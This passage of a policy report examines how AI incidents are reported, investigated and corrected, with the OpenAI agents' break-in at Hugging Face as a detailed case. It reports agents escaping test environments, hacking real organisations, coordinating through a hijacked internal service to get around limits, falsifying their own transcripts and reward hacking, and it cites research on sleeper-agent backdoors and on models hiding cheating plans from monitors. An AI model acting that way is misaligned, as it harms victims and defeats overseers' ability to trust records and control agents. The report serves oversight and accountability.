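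At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents at AI companies. Its scope is broader than that of the guidance on control incidents. On 3 November Hoefer still described Michael's task as designing a process, and no finished version appears to have been made public since.

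Michael's position in the Defense Department could help with serious cyber incidents, because NSA is in the same department and has the experts to analyse them. It could be a drawback for other failures, because if the reports stay within national security agencies, the State Department may not learn that another company's agent has been filling in government forms. Michael will also have to decide whether a report to his office counts as notice to NIST, NSA and CISA, or whether a company has to report the same incident twice during an emergency.

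### Duties that bind companies

California, New York and the European Union (EU) have gone further by writing reporting duties into law. The EU row in the table covers general-purpose models that the AI Act classifies as having systemic risk, mainly the most capable ones.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent risks a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
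| New York RAISE Act, as amended, from 1 January 2027 | critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

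Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes the code and recent American state laws as part of a convergence on written safety policies for frontier developers. Reporting deadlines vary more. For an incident without imminent danger, California gives developers five times as long as New York does.

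California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths that result from losing control of a model or from someone tampering with or stealing its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The visa applications and the police tip meet none of these conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 may also fall below the law's compute threshold. The EU's reporting triggers don't fit either episode well, because nobody suffered serious harm.

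So the laws with penalties would probably not have required a report of either episode, and the federal guidance that does cover such events has no penalties. One reason to keep mandatory reporting requirements narrow is that fining every unreported form submission would produce many reports of little value, most of them written by lawyers. But agencies that hear only about deaths and disasters can't learn much from the smaller failures that precede them.

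Each of these deadlines also starts only when the developer discovers an incident or decides that one has occurred. A company that monitors its agents badly will find fewer incidents to report. A reporting duty therefore works much better alongside a duty to monitor. An agency could check that monitoring by asking for the results of tests like the one with 50 hidden examples.

None of these laws would help the families in the American benefits case. The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, and it separately requires reports of serious incidents involving such systems, including certain violations of fundamental rights. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems until as late as December 2027.

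Congress passed a federal reporting law for cyberattacks, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022, but its main rule is unfinished. CISA's rule would require critical infrastructure companies, such as power companies and hospitals, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Meanwhile, CISA has added questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to its existing form. The answers could help analysts recognise a particular AI agent's methods across several victims.

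### Why companies report too little

Nobody knows how many control incidents have happened. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites in the summer of 2026. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. This is a guess, but the researchers know how weak the monitoring was. The police tip also shows that an event can remain in a company's records for ten weeks before anyone notices it.

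Companies may also withhold what they do know. A candid report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew as it is to a safety engineer. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to describe the event as vaguely as the law allows, or to classify it as something it need not report.

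Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), nobody can use a company's report as evidence in court, although a plaintiff can still obtain the underlying facts in other ways. This seems a good compromise for AI incidents too, because victims keep their right to sue and the company doesn't make its legal position worse by explaining the failure fully to the government. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which keeps them from competitors and journalists but doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the company to produce them.

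Aviation offers a model for reporting less serious events. Pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. The FAA generally won't impose a penalty for an accidental, non-criminal violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes people more willing to talk to it. Similarly, CAISI can't fine AI companies, but companies may be more careful about what they tell it because it has closer ties to the White House.

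GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, wants reporting systems to cover near-misses and to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. Near-misses happen more often than disasters, so analysts can see patterns in them sooner. They are also easier to admit, because there may be no victim. For example, a developer that once saw an AI agent leave the test environment when a practice website failed to load might treat it as a fluke, but an agency that received reports from several developers might notice that agents tend to do this.

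*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition of "incident" that would include many near-misses. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a national security case, a set of claims about why the release is safe. Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident, whether or not it harmed anyone, and the developer would have to notify the government within 24 hours. For example, if the developer had claimed that its agents couldn't reach the open internet, a single successful connection would count as an incident. But a company could reduce its duties by making fewer or vaguer claims, so the government would need someone able to judge the case before release.

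Reading more reports also takes more staff. If 1,000 arrived in three months and each took half a day to read and follow up, they would occupy about eight people full time, which is a quarter or more of CAISSI's likely staff. Severity scores would let analysts start with the worst cases, but the October guidance leaves common scores to future work. The agency could also read a random sample of the minor reports, which would probably be enough to notice a shared cause.

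At the May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum warned against deadlines too short for proper analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports, but both points are reasonable. The EU's code addresses the first with a short initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The forum also argued that sharing information shouldn't accidentally trigger a duty to report. Companies might stop warning competitors about weaknesses if doing so created new legal duties for them.

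### What victims can find out

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the October guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed" (Parnes, 2026). The criticism is partly fair. The guidance does tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for their reports. But it is mainly for the companies that train and test agents, and because it is voluntary, it gives victims no right to an explanation or even to be told of the failure.

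If a test agent breaks into a small company's server, the company needs to know when the agent got in, what it read or changed, and whether it left anything behind. The developer may be able to find all of this in its logs within hours, whereas the victim could spend weeks investigating and still not know that the intruder was an AI agent. A rule could require the developer to tell the victim these facts as soon as it has them, and to correct them later if necessary. Public disclosure is a separate matter, because some victims would rather stay anonymous. IANS reports that Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October report because some of them had asked it to.

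Victims can also report events. California's law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, and anyone can report a cyberattack through CISA's voluntary form. Victims and developers each know only part of what happened. A hospital might report an intruder of unknown origin to CISA while a developer tells Michael's office about an agent that escaped for six hours. An agency can discover that these are the same event only if it receives both reports and both include the times and internet addresses involved.

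## How a failure is traced to its cause

When the benefits office learns that its agent has closed the wrong cases, it doesn't yet know why. AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Brennen therefore recommends that every AI system have a containment plan before it goes into use, setting out what to do with the system during those weeks. For example, the office might let the agent keep sorting files but leave every closure to a caseworker.

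To find the cause, an investigator secures the evidence, works out the sequence of events, runs the system again to see whether the failure recurs, and then changes the conditions one at a time. The companies involved hold almost all the material needed for this. A federal agency that wants to do or check this work needs either their cooperation or the legal power to demand records.

### The evidence to preserve

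Collecting, retaining and analysing evidence is the fifth of the ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. The practices may also apply to an organisation that deploys agents, like the benefits office. For a single wrongful closure, an investigator would want these records:

- The exact model version and its settings. A product name is not enough, because the developer can change the model behind it.
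- All the instructions the model received, including the system prompt, which is the standing text that a developer or deployer puts before the user's request.
- Every tool call, meaning each request the agent made to other software, with the reply that came back.
- The model's written reasoning, in full.
- The environment, including software versions, available files and anything that other agents had left there.
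- The agent's permissions at the time.
- Any human approvals, with what the person saw before giving them.

These records would be split among the office, the builder of the scaffolding and the developer, and the developer might be the only one with the full reasoning. For an agent that reads benefits files, a million runs a year at two megabytes each would take up two terabytes, which cost about $50 a month to store at common cloud prices. The model's internal values would take far more space, but nobody has to store them because someone with the weights and the exact text can recompute them.

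An agent may be able to tamper with its own records. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. The agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, which record what they read, wrote and did. They did this because they wrongly believed the software scoring their test would check how they had reached their answers. Agents had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, all on a small scale. One technique made a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run.

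Cryptography solves part of this problem. A logging system can give each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so that changing any entry later invalidates all the fingerprints after it. If the company sends the newest fingerprint to an agency every hour, the agency can check years later that nobody has rewritten the log, without having kept a copy of it. But the hashes can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. To catch an AI agent that logs false commands, the investigator has to compare the log with a second record that the agent can't access, such as one from the network gateway.

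Ordinary engineering choices can also destroy evidence. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that many agents in its research environment shared one login for an internal service. A record of a shared login shows that an agent logged in, but not which one. The federal guidance recommends single-use infrastructure, which makes it harder for agents to leave things behind for one another. A developer that wipes this infrastructure after each run has to copy the records out first to preserve them.

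Agencies that run AI themselves need good records too. In August, CISA asked them to plan their logging so that they could use the logs after an attack, according to Zorz (2026) in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. Brennen adds that an organisation's policy should include procedures for reproducing an incident and instructions on the chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence and when.

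### Reconstructing the sequence

The investigator next puts every event on a single timeline. For one closure, it might show that the agent asked for a pay stub at 10:02:11, the document service returned an empty page at 10:02:14, the model wrote that there was no proof on file at 10:02:15, and the case closed at 10:02:19. The office's own log might contain only the closure, and someone who read nothing else would probably blame the model. Differences between clocks can also put events in the wrong order. If the developer's clock runs five seconds behind the document service's, the model will seem to have reached its conclusion before the page arrived.

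The timeline should start well before the first visible harm. If closures rose on a Tuesday, investigators should check any change made on Monday night. The timeline should also include successful runs, because comparing them with the failures can show what the failures had in common.

All this identifies only possible causes. For example, wrongful closures might have risen after a model update only because the mail room fell behind that week. The investigator has to run the agent again to tell which explanation is right.

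### Replaying the failure

One replay rarely settles anything, because the agent's behaviour varies. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An investigator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once needs that number to be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a 95% chance of reproducing a failure at least once, an investigator needs 9 replays if it occurs in 30% of runs, 59 if it occurs in 5%, and 598 if it occurs in 0.5%. When the failure rate *p* is small, the number of replays needed is close to 3/*p*, which is a rearrangement of the 3/*n* rule for error-free tests.

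The investigator doesn't know the failure rate *p* in advance, so they have to decide on the lowest rate worth detecting. If 59 replays produce no failure, the rate under those conditions is probably below 5%. That isn't reassuring if the agent handles 100,000 files a year, because an error rate of 0.5% would still harm 500 families.

The formula assumes that the result of one run has no bearing on the next. Runs on the same server at the same time may share a slow document service, and then they tend to fail or succeed together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

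1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of runs in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between runs in the same group. Take 600 replays in 20 groups of 30, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.9, so the 600 runs are worth only about 154 independent ones. They would very probably reveal a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, but they would miss one that occurs in 0.5% nearly half the time.

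Failures are harder to reproduce when agents can communicate, because a note from one agent changes what the next one does. An investigator who runs any one agent alone in a clean environment might never see the failure.

Missing records can make a failure even harder to reproduce. Suppose the agent wrongly closes 5% of files when the document service is slow and none when it is fast, and nobody recorded the speed. If the service is slow in one replay out of ten, the failure rate in replay is 0.5%, and the investigator needs 598 runs instead of 59 to have the same chance of seeing the failure. If someone has since repaired the service, the rate is zero and no number of replays will reproduce the failure. A replay without the failure therefore doesn't clear the system unless the records show that the conditions were the same. The model may also behave better in a replay because it looks like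 a test.

An agency could do this work itself with fairly modest access. It would need the old model version, the instructions and the recorded replies from the tools. Doing 598 runs on a benefits file would not cost much. But if the developer has retired that version and won't bring it back, the agency can't repeat the analysis.

### Changing one condition at a time

Once the failure recurs at a known rate, the investigator can change one condition and leave the rest alone. The results are not always simple. Suppose that the investigator replays the same file 1,000 times under each of four combinations and counts the wrongful closures:

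| | Pay stub arrives | Empty page arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Without the 30-day instruction | 1 | 12 |
| With the 30-day instruction | 2 | 410 |

Neither the empty page nor the instruction does much harm by itself, but together they cause the case to be closed 41% of the time. The builder of the scaffolding could correctly show that removing the office's instruction prevents nearly all the errors, and the office could correctly show the same about repairing the document tool. The investigator should report both causes, and someone else will have to decide who should have prevented the combination.

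Comparing two conditions also takes more runs than seeing a failure once. An investigator needs about 280 runs under each condition to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% failure rate from a 1% rate.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident includes a comparison of this kind. CyberScoop quotes the company's finding that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the public ChatGPT's scaffolding and system prompt. This is strong evidence that the set-up mattered, but the scaffolding and system prompt changed together, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't rule out training as a cause, since a model may keep the underlying tendency and act on it less often. Outsiders would also struggle to verify such a drop. If the rate fell from 5% to 0.05%, they would need 5,990 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure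 at least once.

### The layers of cause

Investigators can sort their findings by the part of the system where the fault arose. In the table, "operator" means the people who run the system. In one case they are the benefits office, and in a test before release they are the developer's own staff.

| Layer | What would point to it | Who holds the evidence | Could an agency repeat the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
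| Training data | the fault disappears after retraining without certain examples | developer | only with the developer's help, unless the data are public |
| Training rewards | training gave high scores to similar behaviour | developer | only with the training records |
| Scaffolding | the fault disappears when other software supplies the same documents | builder of the scaffolding | yes, with the code and tool records |
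| Deployment settings | the fault comes and goes with a model version, prompt or permission | developer and deployer | yes, if the old version still exists |
| Operator | staff wrote a bad instruction or dismissed an alarm | operator | largely, from documents and interviews |
| Outside attacker | a document contained planted instructions | deployer, and sometimes the developer | yes, if someone kept the original document |

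Brennen cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents are a poor guide to today's AI agents, and media reports aren't a random sample. Still, an agency that hired its investigators only from cybersecurity might spend too much time looking for an attacker.

### What looking inside a model adds

Replay can show that a model closes a file when it receives an empty page, but not what the model learned that makes it do so. Researchers can look for that in the training data, the numbers inside the model and the reasoning it writes.

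Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made a behaviour more likely. The most direct method is to train the model again without the suspected examples, but a single run of 10²⁶ operations could cost well over $100 million, so nobody can do this for every suspect. Influence functions give a cheaper estimate. If *f* measures how likely the bad output is, then giving a training example *z* slightly more weight, *ε*, changes *f* by about

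−*ε* ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*).

Here ∇*f* is the direction in which changing the model's weights makes the bad output more likely. The last term, ∇*ℓ*(*z*), is the direction that makes the model worse at predicting the example, and *H* describes how the training error curves around the final weights. The result is large and positive if learning from the example pushed the weights towards the bad output. For a model with billions of weights, *H* is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. The estimate is also only reliable for small changes. If a model learns the same bad behaviour from a thousand documents, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so each can look harmless.

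A simpler approach is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of words of training data in a few seconds for passages that exactly match text in a model's output. Its developers warn that a match doesn't prove the passage caused the output. A federal agency could use this tool today, but only on models with public training data, which excludes the leading American ones.

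Small training experiments give firmer answers. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which the replies contained code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for flawed code for a security class, the effect disappeared. The cause was therefore flawed code given to users who had not asked for it, which an investigator would not have found by searching the data for hostile remarks.

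Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model represent. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether it helps investigations by training a model with a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model through an API, failed. Four teams is a very small sample, but federal testers of American models usually get roughly the same access as the team that failed.

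Researchers can also test a cause directly by changing a model's internal numbers. In Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing Claude's thoughts, researchers found that the model represented the word "rabbit" before it started a line of verse that was to end with it. When they suppressed that concept, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. An investigator might likewise suppress whatever represents missing proof in the benefits agent. However, Anthropic's method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and even a short prompt took hours of human work. The company's 2026 tool for turning internal numbers into sentences usually missed the motive planted to test it. For now, these methods are better at suggesting what to test next than at proving a cause.

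Written reasoning is much easier to use. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested its accuracy by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they knew the hint was a cause and could check whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but an investigator still can't rule out a cause just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

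Reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat is valuable evidence, especially if the model then carries out the plan. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that monitors with access to a model's reasoning caught far more cheating than monitors that saw only its actions. They also found that penalising a model for revealing plans to cheat in its reasoning could teach it to omit them and keep cheating. An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning during training, which only the developer can answer.

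A developer can thus cooperate fully and still have no complete explanation. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text and then reward it on many kinds of task, and a behaviour may depend on several parts of this training together. They can more often establish narrower facts, such as the model's failure rate in a given situation and which change lowers it. This is often enough to correct the failure. The benefits office doesn't need to know which web pages taught the model to treat an empty page as missing proof. Knowing the full cause matters more when the same tendency could appear in situations nobody has tested.

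### The Hugging Face investigation

In the summer of 2026 several developers found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*). Meta disclosed a similar case soon after. The OpenAI case has an unusually detailed public record.

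Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to investigate. It traced about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 16 July it published a post blaming an autonomous AI agent system, and it also brought in the FBI. OpenAI employees found clues in their own logs only over the following weekend, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Hugging Face had good evidence of what the intruder did, but OpenAI had the records that tied the intruder to a particular model.

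OpenAI then investigated itself and published its technical report on 26 August. It brought in outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and asked METR and Redwood to study the models' behaviour. Its records included internal logs, the agents' transcripts, messages the agents had left for one another, and the storage of an internal software service that agents had compromised. OpenAI had preserved that storage on 5 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

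The records go back to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the internal service, which was only supposed to supply software packages. At least one of them had a task that a design mistake had made impossible. In late May an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

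According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The repair addressed weaknesses in one piece of software but not the agents' habit of working together to get around limits, and they soon found another way. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of models trying to solve their test and doesn't attribute it to any single cause. The containment was too weak, and the company had deliberately run the test without some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI also discusses reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and the persistence that developers encourage in agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face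 breach* also reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

The model behind most of the activity had trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. It may plausibly have learned then that both were useful, but this is hard to prove because OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without that exposure and see whether it behaved differently.

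The investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. According to The Decoder, they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Redwood concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring software worked. If Redwood is right, hiding the solutions better would do little to stop them.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that they had looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, so their report covers the missed signals in May and June in less depth. They also stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

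OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit at the end of July. It invited the investigators back in early August to clarify how it had assembled the data and to run more experiments (METR, 2026). After they pointed out gaps, it invited them again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but an agency should not have to depend on a company's willingness to supply missing evidence.

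Readers on the forum LessWrong found the limits on the *Brief independent investigation* surprising, and one wondered whether OpenAI mainly wanted to protect research secrets about the internal model responsible for most of the activity. An investigator without access to such a model can study what it did but can't replay those actions. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the same forum, complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning.

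Johnson reports that critics have also asked why AI companies depend so heavily on a few small non-profits instead of established incident response firms. In this case OpenAI used both. CrowdStrike's expertise is in how intruders move through networks, which doesn't explain why a model tried to get out, so this kind of investigation probably needs both kinds of specialist.

No federal agency appears to have published a check of the causes OpenAI named. The FBI may have investigated the break-in, but criminal investigators mainly try to establish who broke the law. To repeat the analysis, an agency would need the transcripts, network logs, training records and internal model, all of which OpenAI holds. CAISI and NSA probably have people who could do the work, but under the voluntary arrangements they would depend on OpenAI to provide the material.

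Unlike a single developer, an agency could compare cases using records from several companies. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*), which might point to a common cause outside the models. But OpenAI says the Hugging Face failure happened in a test environment that it ran itself, so the vendor can't explain everything. An agency with all three companies' records could find out how much the vendor explains.

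Nobody could investigate every incident this thoroughly. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The METR team spent 18 person-days on site, mostly on one week of one incident. At half a day each, 20,000 incidents would take one person about 43 years. AI systems will have to read most of the transcripts, with people checking a random sample and the worst cases.

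### The outages of November 2026

After several outages between 11 and 17 November, the first question was whether AI had been involved. Separate outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and NSA, and a network fault at the FAA caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

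A cluster like this can happen by chance. If large outages occur independently at an average of one a week, a given week has about a 0.4% chance of five or more, so there is a 17% chance of at least one such week in a year. The true average is uncertain, and outages are easier to notice when people are worried about them. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence of a common cause.

An AI agent might have attacked a system, or an AI system might have written or installed a faulty change. AI might also have contributed indirectly, by finding a weakness that people then repaired too hastily. The Associated Press reports that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and that the patches can themselves cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed NSA's outage to such patching. AI may have worked as intended there, in which case the outage would not be a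 control incident.

NSA and the FAA hold the records of their own outages and can investigate them. Banking regulators can examine JPMorgan's systems. Microsoft and Apple hold their own evidence, and no federal AI office has a general right to inspect it. Even an investigator with access might not be able to check a company's statement that AI was not the cause, because ordinary change records show who installed a patch and when, but not whether AI found the flaw, wrote the patch or installed it.

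## Who can order a faulty AI system corrected, and what correction involves

After the cause of a failure in a general-purpose model is found, the developer or the deployer nearly always makes the correction. No federal agency can order a recall of such a model, as NHTSA can for a car. An agency that wants a change has to persuade the company or use a power that Congress created for other problems.

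### Ways to correct a system

The quickest corrections leave the model itself alone and change what surrounds it.

| Correction | Typical time | Reliability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | minutes to hours | moderate, since the model may not always follow them | may change how it handles other tasks |
| Remove a permission | minutes to hours | high, if ordinary software enforces the limit | the agent can't do some legitimate work |
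| Add a filter | hours to weeks | good against cases like those in its training data | blocks some harmless requests and adds cost |
| Return to an earlier version | about a day | high, if the earlier version lacked the fault | brings back older faults |
| Retrain the model | days to months | uncertain | may disturb unrelated behaviour |
| Withdraw the model | minutes to hours | complete, on the developer's own servers | every user loses the service |

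The benefits office could instruct its agent never to close a case because of an empty page, and the agent would probably follow that instruction most of the time. If the office instead removes the agent's permission to close cases, the case-management software will reject any request from the agent to close one. Caseworkers would then have to handle every closure themselves.

OpenAI used two of these methods in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that restoring it took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

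In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters against 10,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The filters cut the prompts' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they also refused slightly more harmless requests and raised computing costs by about 24%. If each new technique had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 16 of them would have about even odds of succeeding at least once.

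Retraining is the only method on the list that changes what the model has learned, and its results are the hardest to judge. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour from the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with accidental faults, but it is a good reason to test a retrained model on more than the examples that exposed the problem.

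### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer can withdraw a model from all its customers at once if their requests pass through its servers. It cannot shut down or update copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's computers, because those copies don't contact the developer. It can delete the weights from its own page, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. In 2023, for example, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a file-sharing network about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers.

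If Z.ai found a serious fault in GLM-5.2, it could publish a repaired version, and most businesses would probably switch. A criminal who preferred the old version would keep using it. Other developers may also have trained their own models from the faulty weights, and those models could carry the fault under different names.

Officials can still warn businesses that use the old version, ask cloud companies to stop offering it, and help likely victims repair the weaknesses that the model can exploit. These steps don't correct the model, so testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for one the developer can withdraw.

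### What it takes to prove a repair

Suppose the office repairs its document tool, and the agency will allow at most one wrongful closure in 1,000. By the formula for replays, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the tool meets that limit. A repair that brought the rate down to 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, the tool would have to fail no more than about once in 13,400 runs. The tester can instead plan a longer test that allows a few failures, with about 4,740 runs for up to one failure or about 6,300 for up to two. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures beforehand, because anyone who starts again after each failure will eventually get a clean series by luck.

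A company can make the same mistake without meaning to. Suppose it tries ten repairs, each of which leaves the failure rate at exactly 0.1%, tests each one 3,000 times, and submits one that passes without a failure. The chance that at least one will pass is about 40%. An agency that sees only the successful test can't detect this, so it needs the records of every repair the company tried.

The runs also have to include the conditions that caused the trouble. If 1% of files contain empty pages, 3,000 ordinary files will include only about 30 such files, and 30 runs without an error are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10% on those files. The tester should therefore run a separate series with empty pages. Counting the agent's correct closures also helps, because an agent that no longer closes anything would pass the first test.

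This kind of proof doesn't work against an attacker, who searches for the rare input that gets through instead of picking one at random. A tester can hire skilled people to attack the repaired system for a few weeks and report what they tried. That gives some assurance, but it can't give a 95% guarantee, however many tests the system passes.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC probably has the broadest existing power over companies that sell general-purpose models. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whatever the product. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something relevant to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

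If the vendor of the benefits agent had advertised 99% accuracy without testing the agent on photographed pay stubs, the FTC might have a deception case. The families' losses might support an unfairness case, since the families had no say in choosing the software. The FTC could do much less about the office, because the FTC's powers are mainly over businesses.

To investigate a company, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can therefore demand transcripts, test results and training records that CAISI sees only if a developer agrees, although CAISI has more staff who could interpret them.

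The FTC is now using this power on the leading developers. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began that summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. These demands for evidence are not findings that either company broke the law, but Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

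Such cases usually end in a settlement, with an order that often lasts 20 years. The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order.

Some orders have required companies to delete models. In 2021, after the FTC accused the photo app company Everalbum of misleading users, it agreed to delete face recognition models it had built from their photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models it had built with data collected illegally from children. These orders took away the benefit of improperly obtained data. Deletion would be an odd remedy for a model that misreads pay stubs, and deleting a frontier model would destroy something that may have cost more than $100 million and that millions of people use.

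The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is more like a correction. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. The company agreed to stop using such systems for security for five years. It also agreed to regularly test any biometric systems it used later and shut down those whose risks it could not control. The FTC can therefore order testing. It usually relies on the company's reports, and sometimes on an outside assessor, to check compliance. It would need help deciding what tests of a frontier model should include.

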